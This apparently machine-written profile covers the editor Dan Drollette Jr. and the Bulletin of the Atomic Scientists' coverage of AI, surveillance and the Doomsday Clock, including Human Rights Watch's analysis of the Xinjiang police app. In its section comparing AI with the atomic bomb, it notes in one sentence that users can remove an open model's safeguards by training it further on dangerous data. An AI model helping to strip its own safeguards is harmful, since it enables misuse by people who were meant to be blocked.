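# Dan Drollette Jr. and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on AI and other dangerous technologies

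## Drollette's career and the Bulletin up to 2021

Dan Drollette Jr. is a science journalist and the executive editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine and website about man-made threats to human survival. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the Bulletin in 1945. Most people know it for the Doomsday Clock, a symbol, updated yearly, of how close humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 the Clock moved to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been (Salon, 2026).

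Drollette's work relates to AI risk mainly because he helps run a publication that covers AI alongside nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Its experts consider all of these when they set the Doomsday Clock. His background is in general science reporting, and his fullest treatment of digital technology is a set of interviews on digital surveillance that he published in 2022.

### Career

Drollette earned a bachelor's degree in journalism at the University of Missouri and a master's in science writing at New York University. He went to Australia on a Fulbright fellowship and lived there for four years in all. For three years he edited the online weekly of CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. These details come from his American Society of Journalists and Authors profile, *Dan Drollette Jr*, which lists his specialities as physics, wildlife biology and renewable energy technology.

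As a foreign correspondent, Drollette filed stories from every continent except Antarctica for outlets including *Scientific American*, *Science*, *New Scientist* and the BBC's website. In April 2013, Crown published his book *Gold Rush in the Jungle*, about the race to discover and defend the rare animals of Vietnam's "Lost World". He has won awards from the National Association of Science Writers and the Society of Environmental Journalists, according to Penguin Random House's *Dan Drollette, Jr*.

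His posts at the Bulletin are harder to date. *John Mecklin to succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as Editor of the Bulletin* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2013) announced that Mecklin, then deputy editor, would become editor on 1 January 2014. That left the deputy's post open, so Drollette probably became deputy editor in 2014 or later, though he may have worked there in another role first. He was deputy editor by 2021, when the Bulletin published its annual report for 2020, *75 years and counting*. He was executive editor by 29 December 2025, when a newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) carried his choice of the year's best magazine articles. Some online biographies still list him as deputy editor.

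### What the Bulletin covers

The Bulletin's first edition was a six-page pamphlet dated 10 December 1945 (Mecklin, 2020). Its founders wanted to urge fellow scientists to help shape policy, and to help the public understand what the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki meant. According to the Bulletin's *About us* page, they also expected the atom bomb to be "only the first of many dangerous presents" from modern science. Later editors have cited that phrase whenever they widened the magazine's scope.

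The widening was slow, and some people resisted it. The magazine ran a cover story on global warming in 1978, but the Bulletin did not factor climate change into the Doomsday Clock until 2007. Mecklin (2025), in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, interviewed Kennette Benedict, who made that change after becoming executive director in October 2005. When she arrived, the magazine's subjects included human rights and regional conflicts, and it was so short of money that she once raised about $30,000 from friends in a week to cover the payroll. She cut back the range of subjects to concentrate on science and technology.

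Some board members and the *Chicago Tribune* objected that this would dilute the warning about nuclear war, and board members were still arguing about it when Mecklin arrived in 2011. The objectors had a point, because once the Clock covers several dangers, people can no longer tell why it has moved without a written statement. Benedict answered that the founders had cared about all sorts of technologies, and that she was only bringing to the Clock what early issues of the *Bulletin* already contained.

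The Bulletin now says it covers nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, its term for new technologies that could do great harm, such as AI, cyberweapons and synthetic biology. Its editors hold that humans can control all of these dangers because humans created them. The Bulletin does not always classify biological threats the same way. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists biosecurity under disruptive technologies along with AI, while Mecklin, in the conversation with Benedict, counted biological threats as a separate coverage area.

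### How the Clock works

The Doomsday Clock began in 1947, when the Bulletin's newsletter became a magazine and the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for its first cover. She set it to seven minutes to midnight because that looked good to her, according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

For the next quarter of a century, the Bulletin's founding editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the clock himself. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that he did so after talking to advisers in the field. When he died in 1973, the board took over. The Science and Security Board, which sets the clock today, took its present form in 2008, when a vote split the old board of directors in two. A separate Governing Board now oversees money and management.

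The Science and Security Board had seventeen members, according to the annual report for 2020. They included the climate scientist Susan Solomon, the biodefence specialist Asha George, the nuclear scholar Scott Sagan and Herbert Lin, whose work on cyber policy at Stanford was probably the closest to AI. Besides setting the Clock, members advise the editors and suggest new contributors, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page. They consult a second body, the Board of Sponsors, which had eight Nobel laureates when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published its *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026). Sponsors in 2021 with a closer interest in AI included Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher at Microsoft; Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk; and the astronomer Martin Rees, whom Mecklin credits with seeing early that AI might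 threaten human survival.

The members debate the setting, reach a judgement and publish a statement of reasons. Bronson said that nobody feeds data into a computer to get the time. A setting of 100 seconds therefore doesn't correspond to a particular probability of catastrophe, and the difference between two settings reflects only the board's sense that matters have grown worse or better. The board chose 100 seconds in January 2020 and kept it in January 2021. Bronson said at the 2021 announcement that there were bright spots, but that they did not yet justify moving the hands back.

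### Who edits what

Drollette had no seat on either board in those years, and the Clock statement is not an executive editor's job. According to the Bulletin's 2026 job notice, *Editor-in-Chief*, the editor in chief manages all editorial staff and content, has the final say on what appears, reports to the president, and is principal editor and co-author of the Clock statement. Mecklin did this work from 2014 until he retired in 2026, and Sharon Weinberger has succeeded him.

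An executive editor works under that authority. The December 2025 newsletter suggests that Drollette works mostly on the subscription magazine, whose issues usually have one theme and an editor's introduction. Other people run the subject desks. Matt Field led biosecurity coverage in 2020, and Jessica McKenzie took over climate coverage in October 2021 (Ahmed, 2021). AI falls under the disruptive technologies editor, a post Sara Goudarzi held at the time of the New Year newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). A Bulletin article on AI, or a Clock statement about it, is therefore weak evidence of what Drollette thinks unless his name is on it.

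### When AI became a Bulletin subject

Mecklin did more than anyone to bring AI into the Bulletin's coverage. He had lived near a research institute in Pensacola, Florida, that worked on advanced AI projects, and by about 2006 its evening talks had convinced him that AI would matter enormously. When he joined the Bulletin in 2011, it covered nuclear issues, climate and biosecurity. The biosecurity area later became "disruptive technologies", and he told Benedict that he saw an opening in the new name because he could think of nothing more disruptive than advances in AI.

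In the December 2013 notice of Mecklin's promotion, the Bulletin described its subjects as nuclear weapons, climate change, chemical weapons and emerging technologies in the life sciences, with no mention of AI. AI was an established subject at the magazine by 2018, when Mecklin introduced an issue on how new technologies combine into new threats. He named cyberweapons, synthetic biology, AI and advanced robotics as potential threats to civilisation and therefore "part of the Bulletin's purview". By Mecklin's later account, the magazine had run stories about the ethics of AI before then.

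The introduction also shows what the editors then feared from AI. Mecklin asked whether AI and cyberweapons together might upset the nuclear balance that had held since the Second World War, whether swarms of cooperating robots might give some army a sudden advantage, and whether using gene editing, synthetic biology and AI to produce crops that cope with a warmer climate might end in disaster. He insisted that these were expert assessments and no longer science fiction. In each case, the danger comes from AI's effect on something else, such as a nuclear arsenal, a battlefield or a food supply. The list doesn't include a machine that escapes human control altogether, although Mecklin said in 2025 that the early coverage had made the Bulletin a natural home for people who worry about that.

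Drollette's colleagues and outside experts wrote the Bulletin's AI articles in those years. In October 2019 Field wrote one about a senior US Army official under the headline "Build AI weapons first, then design safety". MR Online, a left-wing site that republishes Bulletin pieces, also published it. In the annual report for 2020, the Bulletin's executive chair, former California governor Jerry Brown, warned that cyber technology and AI were adding to the nuclear danger.

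### Drollette's subjects before 2022

In 2020 Drollette, like most of the staff, was busy with the pandemic. Visits to the Bulletin's website rose by 95 percent that year, which Mecklin attributed largely to a steady supply of timely articles, many of them about the coronavirus. On 11 June the Bulletin published Drollette's interview with David Quammen, "How it feels to predict a pandemic". Quammen's book *Spillover* is about animal diseases that cross into people. About ten years earlier he had asked scientists what the next pandemic would look like, and they had told him to expect a virus, probably a coronavirus, that came from a bat in or near a wet market in China. When Drollette shared the interview online, he added that nobody had predicted how unprepared the world would be.

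Two other pieces from that year were about the American government's conduct. On 21 April he wrote about the Environmental Protection Agency's announcement that it would not fine companies for breaking certain rules on water, air and hazardous waste reporting during the coronavirus pandemic. In his headline, he accused the Trump administration of "using a pandemic to gut the EPA". In October, straight after President Trump announced that he had tested positive for COVID-19, Drollette traced the president's movements over the previous week, with a ten-part interactive map of his travels and the meetings he had held without a mask.

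Drollette had a longer-standing interest in climate. The National Observer's *Dan Drollette* page, which lists him as deputy editor, carries an article on the "dinosaur trees" that survived Australia's wildfires and another on young advertising workers who want their industry to drop its oil clients. In the second, he describes agencies that work for oil and car companies as among the biggest indirect contributors to global warming.

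On Slashdot, a technology news site where users submit links with a short comment, the page for Drollette's account, DanDrollette, lists fifteen submissions from these years. Seven concern climate, weather or energy, six concern nuclear weapons or nuclear power, and two concern disease. None is about AI. He wrote the comments, but he used the account to promote colleagues' and contributors' work as well as his own, so a submission shows what interested him but not who wrote the article. In two of the climate submissions, he credits a group of experts that included the Nobel laureate Mario Molina. In another submission, he criticises the new American land-based nuclear missile as expensive, unnecessary and an easy target in its fixed silo. That submission almost certainly links to a 2021 article about a $100 billion weapon, written by Elisabeth Eaves, whose byline appears in a newsletter from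 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

Judging by the nuclear and biological items, Drollette liked stories in which people handle something very dangerous and the arrangements for handling it turn out to be unreliable. His comment on the bombing of Nagasaki is mostly a list of mishaps: a failed fuel pump, faulty wiring, a missed rendezvous, and a bomb that began to arm itself before the plane was halfway to its target. Another item describes a little-known federal agency that must plan for 100,000 cases of a disease nobody has seen before. The item closest to digital technology is about an incident at a nuclear power plant, and in it he calls for the industry to take cybersecurity more seriously.

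## The September 2022 issue on the surveillance state

In September 2022, the Bulletin published a magazine issue on the surveillance state, meaning a state that watches its population continuously, now largely through cameras, phones and software that sorts the data. Drollette wrote the introduction and interviewed Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, Michel Paradis of Columbia Law School and the Russian journalist Farida Rustamova about digital surveillance.

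Drollette wrote that the rapid and dramatic expansion of surveillance in Russia and China had prompted the issue. In his opening paragraph, which RealClearWorld reprinted, he accused Vladimir Putin of trying to return Russia to "the bad old days" of Stalin. Putin had expelled foreign journalists, closed independent newspapers and websites, clamped down on street protest and made it a crime to call the war in Ukraine a war. Drollette's larger claim in the introduction was that the expansion "doesn't stop in Russia or China", according to a Bulletin newsletter that Salisbury CND, a British peace group, reposted as *The Brave New World of the high-tech surveillance state* (2022).

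Nearly everything in that Russian list is old-fashioned censorship and policing, which Stalin carried out without computers. Russia therefore shows what a government may do to people who speak out, but China is the better example of how technology helps a government find them. The Bulletin's filing is consistent with this, since it put the introduction and the Wang interview under disruptive technologies, the heading it also uses for AI, and the Rustamova interview just under interviews.

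In *Facial recognition and the future of privacy*, Leong (2019) had already warned Bulletin readers that elected governments also tend to profile their citizens digitally, and that AI was making it easier to sort the data.

### Maya Wang and the Xinjiang police platform

Wang was Human Rights Watch's senior China researcher at the time and is now its deputy Asia director, according to the organization's *Maya Wang* page. In "The high-tech surveillance state is not restricted to China", she told Drollette how she had learned of China's mass surveillance of ethnic minorities and how it could be "a taste of what is to come elsewhere", according to the Bulletin's summary.

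The evidence behind her reputation is in Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, three years before the interview. The report covers Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Since late 2016 the government has detained them on a huge scale, and credible estimates put the number in "political education" camps at up to one million. Police in Xinjiang use a central system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data about residents and picks out those it rates as suspicious. Officials communicate with it through a phone app.

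Wang found the app while anyone could still download it. In a Human Rights Watch (2019) interview about the work, she said her team checked its digital signature against that of another app from the same developer. The developer was then a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor that built the platform. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, audited the code in late 2018. The engineers couldn't read Chinese and Wang couldn't read code, so they worked out the meaning together. One term referred to people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without the state's permission.

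The process begins with data collection. Officials visit homes, stop people in the street and question detainees in the camps. The app prompts them to enter each person's height, blood type, political affiliation, "religious atmosphere", car and bank account, and the platform links all this to the person's national identity number. The platform also receives data from cameras that recognise faces and number plates, from petrol stations, where drivers must swipe an identity card, and from records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. At some checkpoints, gates known as "data doors" secretly read the identifying numbers of the phones that pass through them.

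The platform then compares these records with what the authorities regard as normal. It flags people whose phones have dropped off the network, who have stayed abroad "too long", who use an unusual amount of electricity, who buy petrol for somebody else's car, or who have a relative with a new phone number. The code lists 36 types of person for special attention. Human Rights Watch's *How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang, China* (2019) gives examples, including people who don't "socialize with neighbors" and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Officials also look for 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp.

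Each flag sends an "investigative mission" to a nearby official. If the flag concerns electricity use, the official sees the dates and the meter reading, visits the household and chooses an explanation from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The official may also search the person's phone. Finally, the official records whether the police should investigate further.

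When the system recognises someone at a checkpoint, the code gives one of three instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. The platform also generates lists of people for officials to consider detaining. Officials can send someone to a camp without charge or trial. A week after police released one man from detention, he set off an alarm as he entered a shopping mall, and officers advised him to stay away from public places. A woman's husband disappeared into a camp after police found WhatsApp on his phone. He had told them it came preinstalled, and she had sent him the receipt for the phone.

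The software seems to have been simple. Much of it followed rules of the form "if this, then investigate", and Human Rights Watch couldn't tell how much the central system used more advanced analysis. Wang called it "crude and labor-intensive" in the 2019 interview. She said the authorities had sent more than a million officials into Xinjiang, some of them to stay in Muslim families' homes and notice things like which door people used. The app also scored the officials. In another 2022 interview, POGO's *China's Surveillance State*, Wang said that the software did not select everyone in the camps, and that some officials seem to have had quotas to fill.

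These findings are strongest on what the app told officials to look for. Human Rights Watch examined a single version, from November 2017, without logging in or connecting to the servers, so it could learn little about how the central platform worked. Former residents' accounts closely match the app's menus, but they come from interviews for an earlier report and don't show how often a given flag led to detention in a camp.

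China defends the surveillance as counter-terrorism. Xinjiang had suffered violence, notably the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, and in March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there in five years. The app tells officials to watch for the families of suicide bombers and for violent videos, but most of the behaviour it flags has no clear connection with terrorism, and much of it is legal in China. No Chinese law limits how long a citizen may stay abroad, for instance. A system that sends police after people for using the back door will produce many false alarms, and the people it wrongly flagged in Xinjiang had no court to turn to.

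The 2019 findings are now old. Wang said in 2022 that Chinese police were trying to move from simple rules to software that looks for patterns in people's movements and relationships, though she warned that companies exaggerated their capabilities. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, says that by November 2025 AI was transforming the Chinese state's system of control.

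### Michel Paradis and what democracies could do

Paradis talked about how smart devices are taking away people's right to keep part of themselves private. According to the newsletter that Salisbury CND reposted, he warned Drollette of "a kind of surveillance capitalism". Surveillance capitalism is a business model in which companies profit by collecting and analysing people's personal data. According to an account in The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, people leave behind far more data than they realise. Companies claim this data as their property and use AI systems to turn it into predictions about behaviour that they can sell. An early example was the click-through rate, which predicts whether people will click on an advertisement.

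According to the Bulletin's summary, Drollette asked which rules, laws, agreements and technological fixes would ensure that "democracies remain democracies". Xinjiang suggests why it is reasonable to ask this about advertising, even though advertisers have no police powers. The police platform there drew on petrol sales, parcel deliveries and electricity meters, all of which produce records for ordinary business reasons. A government can demand such records once they exist, so limiting what companies collect also limits what the state can later take. Wang made much the same point to POGO when she called for laws that bind both governments and private companies.

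Ishan Sharma, a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote *Creating a model democratic alternative to the surveillance state* (2022) for the issue. He argued that democracies should respond to a worldwide decline in freedom and accountability by reforming themselves first. Surveillance was a good place to start, he argued, because it raises questions of justice at home and security abroad. The federation's page *Surveillance Technology & the Global Decline in Democracy* contains two practical ideas of this kind. Cities could pass ordinances that give residents a say before the police buy surveillance equipment, and the United States could work with its allies on export controls.

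*Democracy by Design*, published in December 2020 by the Washington think tank CNAS, had already made a similar argument and proposed that the State Department include countries' digital practices in its annual human rights reports. The weakness of the argument is that an example only works if others want to follow it, and a government that buys cameras to stay in power has little reason to copy a city that lets residents vote on them.

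Ahmed Banafa wrote about "bio-hackers" who inject microchips under their skin so that they can pay by holding a bare hand over a scanner. He asked whether this was a harmless whim or a first step towards life "under the thumb of the surveillance state". The chips seem much less dangerous than phones, which most people already carry everywhere and which the Xinjiang checkpoints could read without their owners' knowledge.

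### Farida Rustamova and reporting from Russia

Drollette's third interview had less to do with technology. In *When it comes to Russia, it's like living in a volcano*, Drollette (2022) spoke over Zoom with Rustamova, who did not disclose her location. She publishes a newsletter, *Faridaily*, and has written for the independent Russian outlets Meduza and TV Rain, as well as BBC News Russian and the *Financial Times*. Drollette wanted to know how independent journalists work when the state disapproves of their subjects, which he listed as corruption, nepotism, the treatment of dissenters and the war. The Bulletin published a condensed version on 8 September. Drollette also published an interview with an independent Russian reporter titled "What do ordinary Russians think?".

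The interview belongs in the issue because journalists are among the first people a surveillance state watches. In May 2025, Meduza's *There's no such thing as safety* (2025) described reporters inside Russia who still risked arrest, surveillance and their families' safety. Meduza also reported that a journalist named Chernykh had turned down an award because he thought the jury favoured outlets based abroad. He works on the Russian side of the front line, in a zone exiled media can't legally enter, and objected that dividing the press into "independent" and "censored" belittles people who still report from within Russia.

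### Is this surveillance confined to China?

Chinese surveillance equipment is clearly not confined to China. Wang (2021), in *China's Techno-Authoritarianism Has Gone Global*, described its use from Ecuador to Kyrgyzstan, and Sharma (2021), in *A Strategy to Blend Domestic and Foreign Policy on Responsible Digital Surveillance*, counted more than 80 countries that used it. Such figures measure sales better than repression, because a traffic department or a secret police force can use the same camera network. It is harder to show that governments elsewhere are using the technology against their own people, but Volinz (2025), introducing a collection of research in *Authoritarian Surveillance*, judged that the practice is "no longer an exceptional or rare" one.

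A recent American case is Operation Metro Surge, an immigration enforcement campaign in Minnesota that had about 3,000 federal agents at its height. Hendrix (2026), in *AI, Surveillance and the Siege of Minneapolis*, said the government was using AI and facial recognition in the operation to silence dissent as well as to find undocumented immigrants. Federal agents shot and killed two people who had been observing and protesting against the operation. One of Hendrix's guests, the Minneapolis campaigner Irna Landrum, described agents photographing residents who came out to watch arrests. Another, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, wanted to stop immigration officers from using tax, health and Social Security records that people had provided for other purposes.

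Hendrix and both guests are critics of the operation, and nobody has reverse-engineered the agents' software as Cure53 did with the Xinjiang app. Their account is good evidence that people in Minneapolis felt watched, but weaker evidence of what the software did. As in Xinjiang, the method is to combine records from many sources and use them to find individuals. But Minnesotans sued, a civil liberties lawyer testified before a House committee, and Democratic leaders demanded a ban on databases of protesters, none of which was possible in Xinjiang.

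The Minneapolis case also complicates the idea that surveillance is spreading from Russia and China. Hendrix pointed out that both American parties had paid for these tools for decades. China's Ministry of Public Security also borrowed from Britain, adopting in 2003 the "intelligence-led policing" that British police had pioneered in the 1990s. Wang told POGO that many of China's predictive systems draw their inspiration from the United States and Britain. In *The future of technology*, published in the Bulletin, Wang, Kaltheuner and Klasing (2023) rejected the idea of a simple contest between democracy and authoritarianism, because people in both China and the United States now live with surveillance everywhere. They proposed five remedies for the United States. Drollette's headline for the Wang interview was therefore right, but "not restricted to China" is safer wording than "spreading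 from China".

### The case for police and security use

Police have good reasons to want this technology. Wang, one of its best-known critics, told POGO that officers once had to watch hours of video to find one person. Cameras with AI make the footage searchable, somewhat like text, so an officer can search a whole city for someone in a red shirt walking north. Chinese police use such systems against dissidents and petitioners, but she acknowledged that they also use them to pursue real crimes.

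Josh Chin and Liza Lin published their book *Surveillance State* in the same month as Drollette's issue. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Josh Chin and Liza Lin* (2022), they called it a misconception that China's digital surveillance is about oppression, although they had no doubt that the Communist Party had used it in dystopian ways. Coda Story gives examples from Hangzhou, Shanghai and Beijing, where surveillance helps to improve traffic and emergency responses. Residents of those cities may well consider surveillance a fair exchange for these benefits, and critics who talk only about Xinjiang don't address that view.

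Human Rights Watch's legal test is one way to separate the two uses. It allows surveillance for a legitimate aim, such as public safety, if no less intrusive measure would work, the intrusion is proportionate to the aim, and an independent body authorises and oversees the surveillance. A judge-approved search of street camera footage for a murder suspect could pass. The Xinjiang platform's stated aim may be legitimate, but the platform fails every other condition. The same cameras can serve both purposes, however, and if a city installs them for traffic, only laws and courts can stop a later government from using them to find its opponents.

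Drollette's conversations with Wang and Paradis are his only known interviews on digital technology. AI is relevant here because it makes surveillance cheaper for governments and companies.

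## How the Bulletin placed AI among the great dangers, 2023 to January 2026

In January 2023, four months after Drollette's surveillance issue, the Science and Security Board moved the Doomsday Clock from 100 seconds to midnight to 90, mainly because of the war in Ukraine and Russia's veiled threats to use nuclear weapons. AI does not appear in the main text of the statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A time of unprecedented danger* (2023), or in the press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023). Under disruptive technologies, the press release covers disinformation, Russian threats to satellites and China's surveillance in Xinjiang. The board mainly asked the United States to keep talking to Moscow.

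OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier. The next statement, *A moment of historic danger* (2024), gave AI its own heading. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board counted AI among several "apocalyptic dangers", along with nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. Mecklin edited all four statements from 2023 to 2026. The Bulletin also published the first in Russian, as *Время беспрецедентной опасности* (2023).

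### The extinction warnings of 2023

In late May 2023, leading figures in AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sara Goudarzi reported the statement for the Bulletin and cited Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Bender thought the industry was raising alarm about extinction to distract people from its own data theft, energy use and biased systems.

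Mike Laws of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), a magazine about the press, then interviewed Mecklin by email for CJR's *Q&A* (2023). Mecklin thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and start writing rules. Laws suggested that AI developers who warn about their own work resemble the Manhattan Project scientists who founded the Bulletin. Mecklin didn't take up the comparison. He said that the Bulletin's staff and contributors had always held conflicting views, and pointed to a *Newsweek* article that the Bulletin's chief executive had co-written, headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century".

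The comparison with the founders is only partly fair to either side. They started the Bulletin after the bomb had fallen on two cities, when nobody could doubt what it did. The AI executives warned about a disaster that had not happened, which is the better time to warn, but they were still building and selling the technology.

Laws also asked whether AI counted towards the Clock in its own right or only through its effect on nuclear weapons. Mecklin replied that the board discusses how the threats intersect, including the automation of weapons and of the systems that command them. He said board members had also discussed experts' disagreements about whether, and how soon, anyone would build a machine superintelligence, but he did not give the board's view or his own.

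The magazine issue that followed in September 2023 was called "The hype, peril, and promise of artificial intelligence". ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the introduction on Mecklin's behalf, according to a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). The magazine asked leading experts whether people can manage AI so that its benefits far outweigh its harms. Two professors argued in an article in the same newsletter that people who worry about humanity should be more scared of humans than of AI, and that AI can help reduce the risks. The introduction demonstrated what the software could do, but it is poor evidence of Mecklin's own opinion, and the CJR interview is much better.

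### What the Clock statements said about AI

In January 2024 the board gave AI a heading for the first time but left the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight. It moved the Clock to 89 seconds on 28 January 2025 and to 85 on 27 January 2026, and it blamed the 2026 move on a failure of political leadership. Nobody can say how many of those five seconds are due to AI.

The board dealt most directly with the extinction warnings in its 2024 statement. In the chapter on disruptive technologies, it called the idea that AI might threaten human existence "highly contested". Some respected experts feared it, while others thought such fears were speculative and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The board argued that AI can do physical harm only through a link to devices that act on the physical world. If somebody connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, the danger to humanity would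 come from the nuclear weapons and not from the AI. The board concluded that the risk lies in bad human decisions about what to let AI control.

This argument leaves out people who act on an AI system's output. The board's section on biology, in the same statement, describes someone without enough expertise using a language model to find, obtain and release a dangerous pathogen, which would not require the model to be linked to any device. The argument also depends on people knowing when they are handing over control, which is doubtful if they do it in many small steps.

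By 2026 the board had stopped setting out the dispute. It noted that the growing sophistication of language models, and their false output, had caused much public debate, before discussing particular uses of AI. The 2026 statement contains no scenario in which an AI system escapes human control, so its "apocalyptic" AI is still mostly AI that makes some other danger worse.

Each year since 2024, the board has made roughly the same argument about disinformation, that AI makes false material cheaper to produce and harder to detect, and that a public that can't agree on facts can't deal with nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. In the Bulletin's *Closer than ever* (2025), the board called the spread of falsehoods a "threat multiplier". In the Bulletin's 2026 chapter on disruptive technologies, it cited AI-generated videos that President Trump had shared to announce the "medbed", an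 imaginary medical device from a conspiracy theory. It also said that Russia and China had used deepfakes, realistic fake videos, in their own campaigns.

These examples show that powerful people spread fakes, but not that the fakes changed what any government did about a nuclear or biological threat. In 2024 the board wrote only that AI-made falsehoods "may be" an important factor. People also believed in medbeds before AI could make videos of them.

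Goudarzi (2025) again paired misinformation with AI in *Introduction*, which opened the technology part of the Bulletin's 80th anniversary issue on 11 December 2025. She called them "two distinct but connected forces" that were shaping society. Generative AI connects them by producing new kinds of false text and images that people can spread on a large scale. She left the question of the larger danger open, quoting Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who wrote that there was "nowhere near a consensus view" on AI's next decade and that this itself was a reason to stay alert.

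The essays after her introduction divide in much the same way. The issue's contents list has one essay on catastrophic AI risk and another on how to research AI's effects, then one on fake media and one on the algorithms that sort people on social media. AI also comes up in an essay on biosecurity and in one from the nuclear part of the issue, on how noise and deception could mislead governments in a crisis. By then the Bulletin's editors were treating AI both as its own subject and as something every other desk had to cover.

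**Military use.** In 2024 the board was most concerned about lethal autonomous weapons, which find and destroy targets without human intervention. It noted American plans to deploy thousands of autonomous, non-nuclear weapon systems within two years. A year later it noted that armies were already using AI to help choose targets in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. In 2026 it wrote that the United States, Russia and China were all bringing AI into their armed forces. It considered this relatively harmless for logistics and planning, but much less so for deciding when to fire weapons.

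The board worries most about AI in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which a state decides to use nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, had said that a human would always make the final decision, but that AI might conceivably be part of the systems that advise on it. The board replied in 2026 that relying too heavily on software whose workings nobody can inspect would be dangerous even with a human in charge. That seems right, because a president with a few minutes to decide can't check the underlying data, so the decision will depend on what the software has picked out as important.

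Herb Lin, the board's specialist in cyber policy, had asked the same question a year earlier. In Dombovari's press release *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025), he asked how and when, "if at all", AI should support the final decision, leaving aside the decision itself. Governments usually promise to keep a human in the loop, but that doesn't answer his question.

The board's description of the danger from AI changed most on biological weapons. In 2024 it feared that chatbots would give individuals the know-how to misuse existing biological agents. In 2025 it warned that terrorists or states might use AI to design weapons for which no countermeasures exist. The Bulletin's 2026 chapter on biosecurity says that AI tools can now design new proteins, including harmful ones, and that "genome language models", trained on genetic sequences instead of text, can design new viruses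 that work. Such tools could let experts make something new for which defenders have no vaccine or test ready, whereas the 2024 fear was that more people could do what experts already can.

The board argued that attackers have the advantage because they can choose when to strike and which biological agent to use, while few safeguards stand in their way. It also thought companies had little incentive to add safeguards. But in 2025 it recognised that governments hesitate to restrict AI in biology because doing so might prevent important discoveries. To turn a computer design into a weapon, somebody also still has to make the organism, keep it alive and spread it. The board did not estimate how much of that work AI can do.

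In 2024 the board wrote that AI, combined with sensors, had made it easier for authoritarian governments to watch citizens and persecute dissenters, and it named China as a leader in this. But the 2026 chapter on disruptive technologies doesn't mention surveillance, the subject Drollette had worked on.

### What the board asked governments to do

In 2024 the board was fairly hopeful about regulation. It praised the European Union's proposed rules, President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley Declaration endorsed by 28 countries after a summit in Britain, and a declaration on military AI supported by 51 states. But it called all of these "only tiny steps". It advised governments to agree first on which areas need common rules, such as military and biological uses, and then on the rules themselves.

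In 2025, the board asked the United States, China and Russia to begin good-faith talks about all the dangers together, but the main text of its statement proposed no remedy specific to AI. In 2026, it asked the three powers to discuss guidelines for AI in their armed forces, above all in nuclear command and control. It also called for international agreements and national regulations to reduce the risk of anyone using AI to create biological threats, controls on deepfakes, and better governance of AI and social media.

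Meanwhile, some of the steps the board had praised were being reversed or challenged. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order, which had called for stronger screening of made-to-order genetic material. The EU's AI Act came into force, but the board reported that the American government and industry lobbyists were pressing to delay or weaken it. The board's 2026 requests are more modest than a general AI treaty, which perhaps makes them easier to agree on. For nuclear weapons, though, a guideline would add something only if it covered the advisory systems as well as the final order to fire.

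### AI and the atomic bomb

The Bulletin's origins make the atomic bomb an obvious comparison for AI. Its fullest response to that comparison came from two outside contributors, Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero. In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), they accepted that both technologies could cause catastrophe, have peaceful as well as violent uses, and set off arms races between great powers. They also found one similarity that helps regulators. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips, and few countries can supply either, so governments can try to control who gets them.

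They thought the differences mattered more. A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb material, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries on roughly those terms. AI has no clear dividing line, because a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Nuclear transfers are also hard to hide because they involve moving reactors, centrifuges, fuel and scientists, whereas anyone can copy an AI model once its developer releases it openly. Users can then cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. Governments ran the nuclear programmes, but companies run AI development, and in 2023 they built 51 notable machine learning models while governments built two.

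The line between civil and military nuclear technology is less firm than Klyman and Piliero suggest. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or, if run for longer, for a bomb. The board wrote in 2026 that nobody knew what had become of more than 400 kilograms of Iranian uranium, already enriched well beyond what power stations need. Still, inspectors can measure enrichment, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of how peaceful an AI model is, so Klyman and Piliero's argument holds.

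Klyman and Piliero concluded that governments should limit what states do with AI, since they can't contain the technology itself. They offered several precedents:

- In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. The two countries could make a similar pledge about AI in influence operations.
- The American and Soviet navies agreed to rules on how close their ships could come and to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could likewise notify each other of AI accidents or of the start of large training runs.
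- The Outer Space Treaty makes states answerable for what their companies do in space, and an AI agreement could do the same.
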